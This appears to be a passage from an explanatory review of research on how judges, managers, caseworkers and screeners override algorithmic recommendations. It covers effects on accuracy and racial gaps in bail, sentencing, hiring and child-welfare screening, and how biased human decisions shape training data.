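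The misconduct rate among the defendants whom judges released was 15.9%, higher than the 14.7% estimated if everyone had been released. Since judges released 83% of defendants, these figures imply a rate of only about 9% among those they detained. This estimate is rough because a one-point change in the 14.7% would move it by about six points. Angelova and colleagues conclude that releasing everyone would have lowered the misconduct rate among released defendants. But it would have raised the number of people who missed court or were arrested again from about 13.2 to 14.7 per 100 defendants.

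The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. Judges' performance in the first half of their cases predicted their performance in the second half, so the differences between them were not just luck. On average, a judge predicted from the first half to be one point worse than the algorithm was 0.69 points worse in the second. Years of experience, political affiliation and a law degree did not predict performance, but former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges.

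To see what the better judges did differently, Angelova and colleagues divided the 62 judges into two groups. They classed judges as low-skill if there was at least a 90% probability that they did worse than the algorithm, and everyone else as high-skill. The high-skill group therefore includes some judges who probably did not beat the algorithm, although the group as a whole reduced misconduct by 1.5 points.

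High-skill and low-skill judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and the defendants in those cases were similar on the facts the algorithm used. The researchers then trained a model to predict each group's decisions from those facts alone. The high-skill judges did better than the model of their own decisions, so they generally had a good reason when they departed from their usual pattern. The low-skill judges did worse than the model of theirs. The part of the high-skill judges' decisions that the model could not reproduce therefore improved accuracy, whereas in the older research that Dawes and colleagues described, the part of expert judgement that a formula could not reproduce added nothing.

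The reports contain some clues to what went wrong for the low-skill judges. They were less likely than high-skill judges to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, though neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. They were also more likely to release people whose reports listed aggravating factors, such as a threat to a victim, even though those factors did predict misconduct.

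After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, low-skill judges cut their release rate for other defendants by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. High-skill judges hardly changed theirs. Across all judges, the misconduct rate among released defendants barely changed after such cases, though this estimate is imprecise.

Angelova and colleagues caution that their estimates are generally too imprecise to identify how well each judge performs, so a court would struggle to use them to give discretion only to its best judges. They suggest that designers could instead add the useful private information to the algorithm, and that courts could tell judges which facts had mattered in earlier cases. In a survey of 28 of the judges, high-skill judges reported putting more weight than the others on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources,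 and less on race.

### Managers who overrule a hiring test

Employers must also decide whether to let managers overrule a test. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that hired people for low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call centre work. The firms introduced an online test of technical skills, personality and cognitive ability that rated applicants green, yellow or red. Managers saw the ratings but could hire whomever they liked.

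The main measure of a good hire was how long the worker stayed. Turnover was a serious problem because the median worker spent the first weeks in paid training and left after 99 days. The firms introduced the test at different times in different places, so the researchers could compare places with the test to places still without it. Workers hired with the test stayed about 25% longer, which shows that the test provided useful information.

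The researchers then looked at 445 managers who had access to the test. They counted an *exception* for each higher-rated applicant who went unhired when a manager hired someone lower-rated, and divided the total by the largest number possible for that group of applicants. Suppose ten greens and five yellows apply for four jobs, and the manager hires three greens and one yellow. The manager has hired the yellow over seven unhired greens, which makes seven exceptions. Hiring four yellows would have made 40, the maximum, so the exception rate is 7 ÷ 40, or 17.5%. The average rate in the study was 22%.

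Hoffman and colleagues could test whether managers' exceptions reflected useful knowledge without knowing how rejected applicants would have performed. Managers who made more exceptions should have hired better workers if they made them only when they had useful private information, and worse workers if they made them because of bias or mistakes. The researchers found that managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner, even among managers with similar applicants to choose from.

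This result is about managers' overall habits and does not mean that every exception was a mistake or that firms should ban exceptions. Hoffman and colleagues cite later theoretical work by Frankel, which found conditions under which a firm does best by limiting how many exceptions each manager can make.

The evidence is also weaker than in the bail study because applicants were not randomly assigned to managers. The researchers also could see who was hired but not who was offered a job, so a manager who hired a yellow after several greens turned down offers would appear to have overruled the test. If greens turn down jobs more often in places where workers also leave quickly, exceptions will be associated with short stays even if managers always follow the test. The researchers tried to limit this problem by comparing managers at the same location, who recruit in the same labour market.

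### Adjusting advice without knowing more

The judges and managers had private information, though most apparently used it badly. *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) tested what happens when people can change a recommendation but have no extra information. Its 292 participants, mostly students in Zurich, predicted how 20 American high school students had ranked in a national maths test. For each high school student, they saw the same nine facts that the statistical model used, such as family background and favourite subject.

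Participants chose whether to receive estimates from the model or from another person, knowing that the two were equally accurate on average. For one group, the estimate automatically became their answer, while the other group could change it first. Both groups earned more for accurate answers.

| | Could not change the estimate | Could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the model over a person | 66% | about 73% |
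| Average error of the final answer, in percentiles | 17.4 | 18.0 |

Letting participants change the estimate made them more willing to use the model and more confident in their answers, but less accurate. The loss in accuracy was small (*p* = 0.04) and covers estimates from both sources, so it does not show how badly people adjust algorithmic advice in particular.

Participants changed 63% of the estimates they could change. They changed 64% of those with smaller errors but only 60% of those with the largest errors, which were off by at least 26 percentiles. When they changed the worst estimates, they changed them by less. Sele and Chugunova conclude that people failed to act as an "emergency brake". But participants had almost no way of recognising a large error. If a student with a discouraging profile does brilliantly, the model and the participant will both estimate too low, because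 nothing in the profile points to the result. A doctor who can examine the patient, or a judge who can read the arrest report, has a better chance of noticing when a score is badly wrong.

The experiment could not show whether greater use of the model would make up for the lost accuracy, because the alternative was just as accurate. In practice, people who reject an algorithm may fall back on something worse. Suppose people who use the model have the errors in the table, and everyone else has a larger average error, *h*, whether or not adjustments are allowed. The average error is 0.66 × 17.4 + 0.34 × *h* without adjustments and 0.73 × 18.0 + 0.27 × *h* with them. Allowing adjustments is better only if *h* is above about 23.7 percentiles. An organisation that can require its staff to use the model does not need to make this trade.

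### When discretion adds information

The Dane County judge also predicted better than the algorithm, so some operators outside Angelova and colleagues' top 10% know something useful. Angelova and colleagues cite a study by Amy Finkelstein and co-authors, which found that doctors and their close relatives are less likely than other patients to follow guidelines on medication. Doctors have strong reason to choose well for themselves and their families, so they may know when a guideline doesn't fit. But a study by Jason Abaluck and co-authors found that measurable differences between patients did not justify most departures from guidelines on atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder.

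Extra information can also determine whether advice helps. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring and co-authors gave professional radiologists AI predictions, with or without contextual information such as the patient's history. According to Angelova and colleagues, the predictions raised radiologists' average accuracy only when they also had the contextual information. A hospital that tested the AI using images alone could therefore wrongly conclude that it did not help doctors.

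The most detailed evidence in favour of discretion comes from college advising. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) studied a programme at Georgia State University in which software warned advisers about students at risk of falling behind. In a randomised trial, 520 students received this support and 517 received standard advising. After four years, students in the programme had grades 0.16 points higher on average and had earned six more credits. After six years, their graduation rate was 7 percentage points higher.

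The trial showed that the programme worked, but not whether the software or the advisers were responsible. Schechtman and colleagues therefore examined the advisers' records of 5,269 meetings. The advisers had noted which of 20 kinds of help they gave, such as correcting a student's schedule or suggesting career counselling. The researchers compared students who were alike on the facts available to an algorithm, including school grades, test scores and family finances. If advisers used relevant private information to choose among such students, their choices should correlate with how the students did later.

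Five kinds of help passed this test. Schechtman and colleagues estimate that advisers plausibly used private information to target about two-thirds of the help they gave. The advisers' written comments support this estimate, as they mention money troubles, career goals and personal circumstances that an administrative record might not include.

However, an adviser can pass the test without any special knowledge. Suppose an adviser tosses a coin to decide who gets career counselling, and the counselling improves students' grades. Students who got it will do better than others with the same record, so the adviser's choices will be related to grades. Schechtman and colleagues prove that records of what advisers did and how students fared cannot show on their own whether advisers have special knowledge. A better test would randomly assign students to get either the help their adviser recommends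 or the help a formula chooses.

Georgia State was also the only one of the 11 institutions in the wider trial with significant positive effects. Its five advisers had special training and could meet students repeatedly, whereas the bail judges had a report and a hearing of a few minutes. The advisers' ability to ask for missing information may matter more than any difference in skill between them and the judges.

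### What the measured outcome leaves out

The most serious objection to these studies is that operators may properly care about more than the outcome researchers measure. Suppose a judge can release only one of two defendants. The first has a 30% chance of missing court, while the second has a 40% chance but is the only carer for a small child. A judge who releases the second defendant for the child's sake will look bad at predicting missed court dates, even if the judge knows both risks exactly.

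This objection is weaker for Angelova and colleagues' study because the law in that city allows bail judges to consider only the risk of missed court dates and new arrests, and the court tells them so. The same comparison would be much less suitable for sentencing or college admissions, where officials may legitimately pursue several goals.

Judges may still care more about some kinds of misconduct than others. A judge focused on preventing violence might release many people who forget their court dates. When the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm, almost the same as before. They also compared judges with the algorithm separately by defendants' race, age and education and by the seriousness of the charge. If judges were deliberately lenient towards young people, for example, this would not affect a comparison among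 young people only. In each group, at least 74% of judges did worse. These checks cannot rule out a preference for something the researchers did not group defendants by, such as having children.

Another approach tests whether any consistent set of priorities could explain a judge's decisions. Courthouse News reports that Ashesh Rambachan analysed 758,027 pretrial decisions in New York City and found that at least 32% of judges were "inconsistent with expected utility maximization". A judge who maximises expected utility weighs the chance of each possible result by how good or bad it is. Such a judge may care a great deal about liberty or very little, so a judge does not fail the test just by being unusually lenient. This lower bound is far below the 90% of judges who did worse than the algorithm in Angelova and colleagues' study, but the two figures come from different cities and measure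 different things. A judge can have consistent priorities and still predict less accurately than an algorithm.

The hiring study raises the same concern, because a manager might accept shorter stays in exchange for more productive workers. Hoffman and colleagues had hourly output data for about a quarter of the workers and found no evidence that managers who made more exceptions hired more productive people. The workers did their tasks individually, so skill at teamwork would have mattered little. In other jobs, a manager might have good reasons for an exception that neither length of stay nor hourly output would capture.

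An outcome may also be a poor measure of what it stands for. The bail study counts new arrests, not new crimes. If police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, its residents are more likely to be arrested for the same behaviour. An algorithm trained on arrests will learn this pattern, and a judge who correctly discounts it may look inaccurate.

Operators can also change the outcome they are trying to predict. High-skill bail judges were 12.8 percentage points more likely than low-skill judges to order pretrial supervision, and 9.3 points more likely to set conditions about drugs or alcohol. If supervision helps people get to court, some of these judges may have been better at preventing misconduct than at predicting it. Replacing them with an algorithm that only chooses between release and detention would lose that benefit.

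Finally, some of a judge's overrides can be good even if they make decisions worse on average. Suppose a judge is right to detain people who threaten witnesses but wrong to detain people from out of state. If out-of-state defendants are more common, the judge will do worse than the algorithm overall, but a court that removed the judge's discretion would also lose the good overrides. If judges had to record the reason for each override, the court could check which kinds of reasons improved decisions and allow only those.

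## Whether human discretion widens or narrows gaps between groups

Overrides can make decisions less accurate without favouring any group, or more accurate on average while widening the gap between groups. *Algorithmic Fairness in Business Analytics* (De-Arteaga, Feuerriegel and Saar-Tsechansky, 2022) treats fairness as a property of decisions, which may be unfair because of the algorithm's output or something else in the system around it.

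### Three gaps to compare

A researcher needs three figures to find out how discretion affects the gap between groups. The *earlier gap* is the gap in the decisions operators made before they had the algorithm. The *recommendation gap* is the gap that would result if operators followed every recommendation. The *final gap* is the gap in the decisions operators make with the algorithm's advice.

Suppose two child-protection offices each start using an algorithm to help decide which families to investigate. The table shows how many percentage points more often each office investigates families from group B.

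| | Earlier gap | Recommendation gap | Final gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office X | 12 | 6 | 9 |
| Office Y | 4 | 20 | 9 |

The last two columns show that discretion widened the gap by 3 points in office X and narrowed it by 11 in office Y. Compared with the time before the algorithm, though, the gap has shrunk by 3 points in office X and grown by 5 in office Y. Both comparisons are correct. The first helps an office decide whether to automate its decisions, and the second helps one decide whether to drop the algorithm.

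Neither office's caseworkers need to have used the advice differently for the two groups. Suppose they follow a share *k* of the recommendations, the same share for each group, and otherwise decide as they did before. Then

final gap = (1 − *k*) × earlier gap + *k* × recommendation gap

With *k* = 0.5 in office X and about 0.31 in office Y, the final gap is 9 in both. When operators use advice even-handedly in this way, the final gap always lies between the other two. A final gap outside that range suggests that operators followed advice more often for one group, or that something else changed at the same time. A gap inside the range does not prove that they were even-handed, because different kinds of uneven use can cancel out.

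None of the three figures measures discrimination directly, because groups may differ in the behaviour that the decision is about. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull estimated that about two-thirds of the difference in release rates between white and Black defendants in New York City came from judges treating people with the same potential for misconduct differently. *Measuring racial discrimination in algorithms* estimated that an algorithm trained on data from the city, without race or ethnicity, recommended release 8 percentage points more often for white defendants than for Black defendants with identical potential for misconduct. So neither the judges nor the algorithm is a neutral baseline, and the two estimates do not measure what judges would do with that algorithm's advice.

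### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

All three gaps can be seen under Kentucky's 2011 law, which recommended that judges not set money bail for defendants with low or moderate risk scores. Defendants who cannot pay money bail can spend a long time in jail. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a man arrested in Kentucky in 2018 on drug, traffic and gun charges. The judge set bail at $7,500, and the man spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

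The law's recommendation was a big change from existing practice. About 90% of cases had a low or moderate score, but judges had been granting release without money bail ("lenient bail") in only 32%. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a brief reason over the phone, such as "flight risk".

In the 2024 version of the study, Albright compared how often white and Black defendants received lenient bail.

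| | White minus Black, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Before the recommendations | 1.4 |
| If judges had followed every recommendation | 3.3 |
| After the recommendations | 9.3 |

If Kentucky's judges had followed the recommendation equally often for both races, the final gap would have been between 1.4 and 3.3 points. The actual gap was nearly three times the top of that range. Albright estimates that the recommendation raised the chance of lenient bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. The difference of about 8 points (standard error 3.5) also appeared when Albright compared defendants with identical risk scores. High-risk defendants, for whom the law made no recommendation, showed no consistent racial gap before or after it took effect, which makes it harder to attribute the difference to some other change in how Kentucky's courts treated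 Black defendants.

The recommendation gap was small partly because the legislature set a generous cut-off. White defendants were 10 percentage points more likely than Black defendants to have a low score rather than a moderate or high one. If the law had recommended lenient bail only for low scores, the recommendation gap would have been 10 points, and the same decisions by judges would have seemed to narrow it slightly. Whether discretion seems to widen a gap therefore depends on the cut-off, as well as on the algorithm and the people who use it.

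The evidence for the earlier gap is fairly limited. Kentucky changed its scoring method in March 2011, so Albright had less than three months of usable decisions from before the law took effect. Black defendants also made up only 16% of the cases. Albright's 2025 version focuses on how recommendations affected judges overall and leaves the racial analysis out of its main text.

### Even-handed judges and an uneven state

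The gap in Kentucky widened mainly because the judges who responded least to the recommendation saw the most Black defendants, and less because individual judges treated Black and white defendants differently. When Albright allowed the response to vary by judge, the racial difference shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. Judges whose caseload had 10 percentage points more Black defendants increased lenient bail by about 4 points less.

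The earlier example of enthusiastic and sceptical caseworkers works the same way, but differences between counties can also create a gap where none existed. Suppose a rural county and an urban county each have 1,000 defendants with the same risk score. Before the law takes effect, the judge in each county grants lenient bail to 30% of them, regardless of race. Afterwards, the rural judge becomes more lenient and the urban judge ignores the recommendation.

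| | Rural county | Urban county | Whole state |
|---|---|---|---|
| White defendants | 900 | 600 | 1,500 |
| Black defendants | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Lenient bail after the law, either race | 50% | 30% | |
| White defendants given lenient bail | 450 | 180 | 630 (42%) |
| Black defendants given lenient bail | 50 | 120 | 170 (34%) |

The state now has an 8-point gap, which would disappear if the urban judge followed the recommendation as often as the rural judge does. Training judges to notice their own prejudice would not reduce it.

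Race may still have influenced the judges' behaviour. A judge can be harsh to everyone in a county because many of its defendants are Black. Albright suggests that elected judges in racially mixed places may expect the recommendation to give them less political protection if a released defendant commits a crime. This would fit a study of Southern US courts by Benjamin Feigenberg and Conrad Miller, which found that punishment was most severe where about 40% of defendants were Black. But mixed counties in Kentucky differ from white ones in other ways. The relationship between a judge's caseload and response was about as large after Albright accounted for judges' experience, elections and local crime, but it lost statistical significance once the analysis included whether the county was rural.

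Megan Stevenson, who first studied the Kentucky law in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), reached the same conclusion about its racial effects. Judges with more white defendants became more lenient, but she found no change in racial disparities once she accounted for each court's own trend over time. Stevenson also found that the law's effect on judges faded as they returned to their old habits. In the formula, *k* falls over time and the final gap moves back towards the earlier one, so the gap measured in an algorithm's first year may not last.

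### Young defendants and Black defendants in Virginia

In the early 2000s, Virginia began scoring people convicted of nonviolent felonies on their risk of reoffending. Sentencing guidelines recommended diversion, an alternative to jail or prison, for those with low scores. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that defendants who just qualified for the recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those who just missed it, but that judges diverted fewer than half of all defendants who qualified.

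Young defendants and Black defendants both tended to have high scores, so both groups stood to lose from the tool. Stevenson and Doleac compared sentences before and after the tool was introduced, using defendants ineligible for scoring to account for other changes over time. They then simulated what would have happened if judges had followed the tool. The table shows how much the chance of incarceration rose for each group relative to the comparison group.

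| | If judges had followed the tool | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants under 23, compared with older ones | 15 points | 4 points |
| Black defendants, compared with white ones | 3.7 points | No detectable change |

Judges therefore shielded young people from most of the tool's effect. Among defendants with the same score and the same recommended sentence, judges were 6 to 7 points more likely to divert those under 23. Even so, young defendants were worse off than before the tool. Relative to older defendants, they became more likely to be locked up and their sentences grew by about 12%. Both comparisons are needed, because comparing judges only with the tool makes their discretion look good, while comparing only sentences before and after makes the tool look bad.

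It is harder to say whether the leniency was good. It fits the long-standing norm of mercy towards the young, but age is also one of the best predictors of reoffending. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that the tool reduced reoffending, and they think judges' reluctance to lock up young people is part of the reason. In their 2024 version, they conclude that strict adherence to the tool would have reduced incarceration but lengthened young people's sentences. Some of the harm from discretion fell on older defendants with low scores, whom judges did not divert even though the tool recommended it.

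Stevenson and Doleac detected no change in the racial gap, but their study could easily have missed a small one. The 4-point rise for young people is about 27% of what the tool would have produced on its own. If judges had passed on the same share of its racial effect, the gap between Black and white defendants would have grown by only 1 point. The study also could not rule out a moderate increase, of up to 12%, in Black defendants' relative sentence lengths. The simulated 3.7-point increase in the racial gap is also uncertain, since it shrank and lost statistical significance when they assumed that some diverted defendants would get short jail terms instead of none.

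They then looked separately at the half of judges whose decisions changed most at the cut-off for diversion. In those courts, Black defendants' chance of incarceration rose by about 4 percentage points relative to white defendants', and their sentences rose by about 17%. The rise in incarceration was only marginally significant, while the evidence for longer sentences was stronger. Part of the increase came from Black defendants' higher scores, and the rest came from judges, who were more likely to be lenient to white defendants with high scores than to Black defendants with the same scores. Stevenson and Doleac call this analysis exploratory, and judges who respond strongly to a tool may be unusual in other ways. Still, the result suggests that the gap can grow in some courts even when the statewide average doesn't show it.

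A later Virginia study by Yi-Jen Ho covers more than 50,000 drug, fraud and larceny convictions. According to Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders*, Ho found that judges rejected recommended alternatives to jail disproportionately often for Black defendants, whose jail terms averaged a month longer than those of similar white defendants. The gap between men and women narrowed, however. In both studies, Black defendants benefited less from discretion, but Ho found this among defendants with low scores, whereas Stevenson and Doleac found a significant racial difference only among those with the highest scores.

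Ho also argues that following the advice reduces reoffending. Among defendants recommended for an alternative punishment, about 14% reoffended when judges followed the recommendation, compared with about 26% when judges jailed them. But judges chose whom to jail, and if they had noticed warning signs in those defendants' files that the tool did not count, this group would have reoffended more often whatever the sentence.

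As in Kentucky, the effect faded. The difference in sentences at the cut-off was largest in the tool's first two years, and in most later periods Stevenson and Doleac could not distinguish it from zero. Judges diverted 45–50% of low-risk defendants in the early years, but 35–40% by 2017. They may have decided that the tool was not useful, or stopped thinking about it once the training sessions ended.

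### Richer and poorer defendants with the same score

In court records, the algorithm usually gives two groups different scores, so researchers have to separate its effect from the judges'. An experiment can avoid this by giving both groups the same score. In *Impact of Risk Assessment on Judges' Fairness in Sentencing Relatively Poor Defendants*, Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2019) asked 340 American judges to sentence a fictional defendant. They varied whether the defendant was relatively poor or relatively affluent, and whether judges received a risk assessment. The assessment gave both defendants the same score, so there was no gap in the recommendations. Any gap in the sentences from judges without an assessment served as the baseline, like the gap before an algorithm is introduced in a real court.

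Risk information made judges less likely to incarcerate the affluent defendant and more likely to incarcerate the poor one. The algorithm was not biased against affluent people, so judges cannot have been correcting for such a bias. A general tendency to trust or distrust risk scores also cannot explain why the same information had opposite effects on the two defendants' sentences.

The experiment did not establish why this happened. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a risk assessment may trigger negative stereotypes about poor people. Another possibility is that judges ordinarily see poverty as a hardship that makes a crime less blameworthy, but see it as a sign of future crime once a risk score draws their attention to whether the defendant will reoffend. This could happen without any change in what judges believe about poor people.

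The main objection is that the experiment used vignettes, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a courtroom. In Virginia's records, by contrast, Stevenson and Doleac found that judges were more likely to divert unemployed defendants than employed ones with the same score, which looks more like sympathy than prejudice. The findings do not directly contradict each other, because unemployment is not the same as poverty and the Virginia comparison does not show how the same judges treated unemployed people before receiving scores. Still, the experiment alone is not enough to show that risk scores hurt poor defendants in practice.

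### Screening reports of child abuse

The best-known evidence in favour of discretion comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where hotline staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Since 2016, a program called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given them a score from 1 to 20 for a child's long-term risk of further involvement with the child-welfare system. Staff can talk to the caller and look up the family's records before they decide.

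For a time, a technical fault made the tool miscalculate some of its inputs, so staff saw scores that were too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova worked out what the scores should have been to test whether staff noticed the mistakes. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

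Part of this pattern could arise without anyone catching an error. A screener who never looks at the score, but investigates 70 of 100 families who really are at high risk and only 40 of 100 whose high score is a mistake, will appear to follow correct scores and resist wrong ones. The study also found that staff changed their decisions when the county introduced the tool, which partly answers this objection because it means they were not ignoring the tool altogether. A more important limit is that a data-processing accident caused the wrong scores. Staff who can spot a score that does not fit the family's file may not spot one that is too high because police, schools or neighbours report Black families more readily.

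In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Cheng and co-authors analysed four years of the hotline's decisions and interviewed its staff. Following the algorithm alone would have meant investigating Black children 20 percentage points more often than white children, whereas the gap was 9 points when staff used the algorithm to help them decide. Staff said they weighed the whole situation and made allowances for what the algorithm could not take into account.

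The fall from 20 to 9 points compares the recommendation gap with the final gap. It shows that the gap would have been larger if the county had handed the decision to the algorithm, but not that the county's decisions became more equal after the algorithm arrived. Office Y in the first example had the same two figures, and its gap had more than doubled. Staff also need not have corrected any bias. If their own decisions would have produced a gap below 9 points, they could have reached 9 by following some of the advice, equally often for both races. The interviews are evidence that staff did more than this, but people are not always right about why they made a decision.

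A smaller gap is also harder to interpret here than in a bail court, because an investigation can harm a family that has done nothing wrong but may rescue a child who is being hurt. If staff narrowed the gap by dismissing mistaken reports about Black families, they helped those families, but if they dismissed well-founded reports, some Black children lost protection that white children received. Measuring accuracy does not fully resolve this ambiguity, because the later events that researchers can observe, such as a child's removal from home, are themselves decisions by the child-welfare system.

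A field experiment by the economists Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills, *Better Together?* (2025), gives better evidence on whether such a tool helps. They randomly varied whether child-protection workers could see a risk score. Access to the score reduced serious injuries among the children and narrowed racial disparities. Because access was random, changes over time cannot explain the result, as they could in a comparison of years before and after a tool's introduction. The trial provides the comparison missing from the Allegheny figures, but for a different agency and different workers.

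### Why operators help in some places and not others

Kentucky's judges and Allegheny's hotline staff started from very different recommendations. Almost any independent judgement will reduce a recommendation gap of 20 points and increase one of 3 points. If operators' own decisions have a gap of 10 points and they follow half of all recommendations in both groups, the same operators will turn a 20-point gap into 15 points and a 3-point gap into 6.5. Some of the contrast between the two places may therefore have nothing to do with the operators. But the different recommendations cannot explain all of it, because the final gap in Kentucky was far outside the range that even-handed use would produce.

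How each system divides its cases also matters. Allegheny's hotline is a single office serving one county. Kentucky's elected judges serve separate counties with very different racial makeups, so when judges disagree about the recommendation, the results can easily differ by race. A state agency that introduces the same tool in dozens of offices will probably see results more like Kentucky's than Allegheny's, even if its caseworkers are as careful as Allegheny's.

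Operators also differ in what they can find out. A Kentucky judge heard about a defendant from a court officer and decided within minutes, whereas hotline staff could question the caller and check records. But more information does not guarantee more equal decisions. Schechtman and colleagues describe research by Li on peer review, in which experts could reduce or worsen an algorithm's bias, depending on their existing habits of judgement.

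Virginia shows why operators shouldn't be sorted into helpful and harmful ones. The same judges, using the same tool and files, used their discretion to protect young defendants but gave Black defendants less of its benefit. Those courts recognised youth as a reason for mercy, so judges shared a norm about which way to depart from the score. They had no such norm for race, and each judge's departures could reflect sympathy, stereotype or habit.

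A court or agency can measure its own three gaps if it plans ahead. In a randomised trial like the one in Dane County, it can measure the gap in unassisted decisions from the cases without advice, the final gap from the cases with advice, and the gap that automation would have produced from the stored recommendations. All three measurements then cover the same kind of defendants over the same period. If several judges take part, the court or agency also has to compare defendants who came before the same judge, or it could mistake a difference between courtrooms for a difference in how each judge treats the groups.

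## How operators and algorithms pass errors to each other

The three-gap comparison treats the algorithm as fixed. But developers often train algorithms on people's past decisions, and people who work with an algorithm can learn to repeat its mistakes. An error can therefore start with one operator, enter the algorithm and reach other operators as advice.

### Past decisions as training data

Developers train an algorithm on the facts of many earlier cases, each with a *label*, the answer the algorithm should predict. The label may be a later event, such as a missed court date, or a human decision, such as a diagnosis. An algorithm trained on human decisions learns to imitate them, including the prejudices they reflect.

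Hiring records often mix decisions with events. Suppose a firm counts an applicant as a success if it offered them a job. A recruiter first had to choose the applicant for an interview, which the applicant then had to pass. The firm therefore records good applicants as failures if no recruiter chose them.

Cowgill (2019), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines*, shows that an algorithm trained on such records can still be less biased than the recruiters if the recruiters were inconsistent enough. In the model, a recruiter repeatedly chooses one of two applicants to interview. Suppose applicants from group B would pass 60% of interviews and applicants from group A only 30%, but the recruiter prefers group A. Random influences such as mood or the weather sometimes lead the recruiter to choose group B anyway. The algorithm learns what share of each group's applicants received offers,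 then always picks the applicant from the group with the higher share.

| Interviews the recruiter gives to group B | Group A applicants with offers | Group B applicants with offers | Algorithm picks | Recruiter's interviewees who pass | Algorithm's interviewees who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 0% | A | 30% | 30% |
| 20% | 24% | 12% | A | 36% | 30% |
| 40% | 18% | 24% | B | 42% | 60% |

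A perfectly consistent recruiter leaves no evidence that group B is better, so the algorithm copies the prejudice exactly. If the recruiter gives group B 20% of the interviews, the algorithm makes things worse, because group B loses even the interviews it used to get by luck. If group B gets 40%, the algorithm detects its success and corrects the recruiter's mistake. The algorithm switches from worsening the bias to correcting it when group B's share of the interviews rises above a third.

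If group A's applicants passed 50% of interviews instead of 30%, the recruiter would have to give group B more than 45% of the interviews. Slightly inconsistent choices can therefore be enough to reveal a large mistake, but choices must be nearly random to reveal a small one. Random disagreement between recruiters is as useful as one recruiter's changing moods. Cowgill suggests that experts may supply worse training data than novices if they are more consistent and no less biased.

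The result depends on the recruiter's inconsistency being unrelated to applicants' quality. If recruiters chose group B applicants only when they noticed an excellent reference that the algorithm could not see, the successes of those few would be weak evidence about the rest of the group. The result also depends on interviewers judging both groups fairly. If they wrongly failed half of the group B applicants who deserved to pass, the two groups would have the same pass rate, and no amount of inconsistency among recruiters would reveal group B's advantage.

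The algorithm needs so much noise partly because its data don't distinguish applicants who failed an interview from those who never had one. If the firm recorded who was interviewed, its engineers could compare pass rates among interviewees only. That would be enough to correct the bias even in data from the recruiter who gave group B 20% of the interviews.

Good performance on old hiring records doesn't show that an algorithm has reduced a recruiter's bias. An algorithm predicts a consistent recruiter's choices more easily than an erratic one's, so it fits the records best when it has only copied the recruiter. Cowgill warns that engineers who avoid data their models fit poorly will avoid the settings where an algorithm could reduce bias most.

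### A hiring experiment

*Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) reports a field experiment at a large company that was hiring software engineers. The company had trained an algorithm on several hundred thousand past applications to predict who would get a job offer. Over about a year, the algorithm scored roughly 40,000 new applicants and gave about 800 of them at least a 10% chance of an offer. A random half of the 800 automatically got an interview, while the rest went through the usual human screening. Neither the interviewers nor the applicants knew about the experiment.

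Human screeners interviewed about half of the applicants in their group. Automatic interviews raised the share interviewed by about 30 percentage points, and most of those still not interviewed had already withdrawn. The experiment therefore shows what happened to applicants whom the algorithm rated highly but the screeners would have rejected, which ordinary hiring records cannot show.

Of these extra interviewees, 37% passed. Cowgill reports that they were 14% more likely to pass than applicants whom both the algorithm and the screeners chose, and 18% more likely to accept an offer. Once hired, they wrote and deleted more lines of code, a crude measure of productivity. They were also more likely to be women, members of racial minorities, graduates of less prestigious colleges or people without a referral.

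These comparisons rest on small numbers. Each half had about 400 applicants, and the algorithm added only about 120 interviews and 44 offers. The evidence for Cowgill's explanation is also incomplete. According to the introduction to the 2020 draft, the algorithm's advantage was greatest for applicants whom recruiters had rarely chosen but judged inconsistently, as the model predicts. But the section meant to present the role of noise is empty, and Cowgill (2023) still listed the study as a working paper in a CV. The experiment is good evidence that an algorithm trained on biased decisions can improve on them, but weaker evidence that noise was the reason.

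When the company told screeners that the algorithm had recommended an applicant, they agreed with it in 85% of the applications still active, compared with 60% when they didn't know. Deferring may have been sensible, since their own ratings added nothing to the algorithm's predictions of who would pass. But if screeners mostly approve what the algorithm recommends, the records used to train the next version will contain few of the accidental choices that could expose its mistakes.

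A firm can also explore deliberately instead of relying on those accidents. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) note that standard hiring algorithms select from groups with a proven record and don't gather information about others. They built a résumé-screening algorithm that also gives weight to what the firm could learn by interviewing people from under-represented groups. This directs interviews to the applicants the firm is most uncertain about, whereas a recruiter's bad mood changes who gets interviewed in random ways.

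### Learning from choices made in a hurry

The speed of past decisions can also affect how much bias an algorithm learns. A research brief from the Becker Friedman Institute describes an experiment in which participants chose films that strangers had recommended. The researchers randomly gave each stranger a name suggesting membership in the participant's own group or another one. Participants preferred recommendations from their own group, especially when rushed. An algorithm trained on the rushed choices ranked the other group's recommendations lower than one trained on unhurried choices did, and its bias was easier to detect than the participants' own.

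The researchers then audited two Facebook algorithms. The News Feed, which orders posts, ranked posts by friends of another race lower than posts by friends of the user's own race, even when the user was equally interested in both. The researchers detected no such bias in People You May Know, which suggests new friends. The results were similar for Hindu and Muslim users in India. Users said they scrolled through posts more automatically than through suggested friends, which would explain the difference. But the two products differ in many other ways, so the audit is weaker evidence for this explanation than the film experiment.

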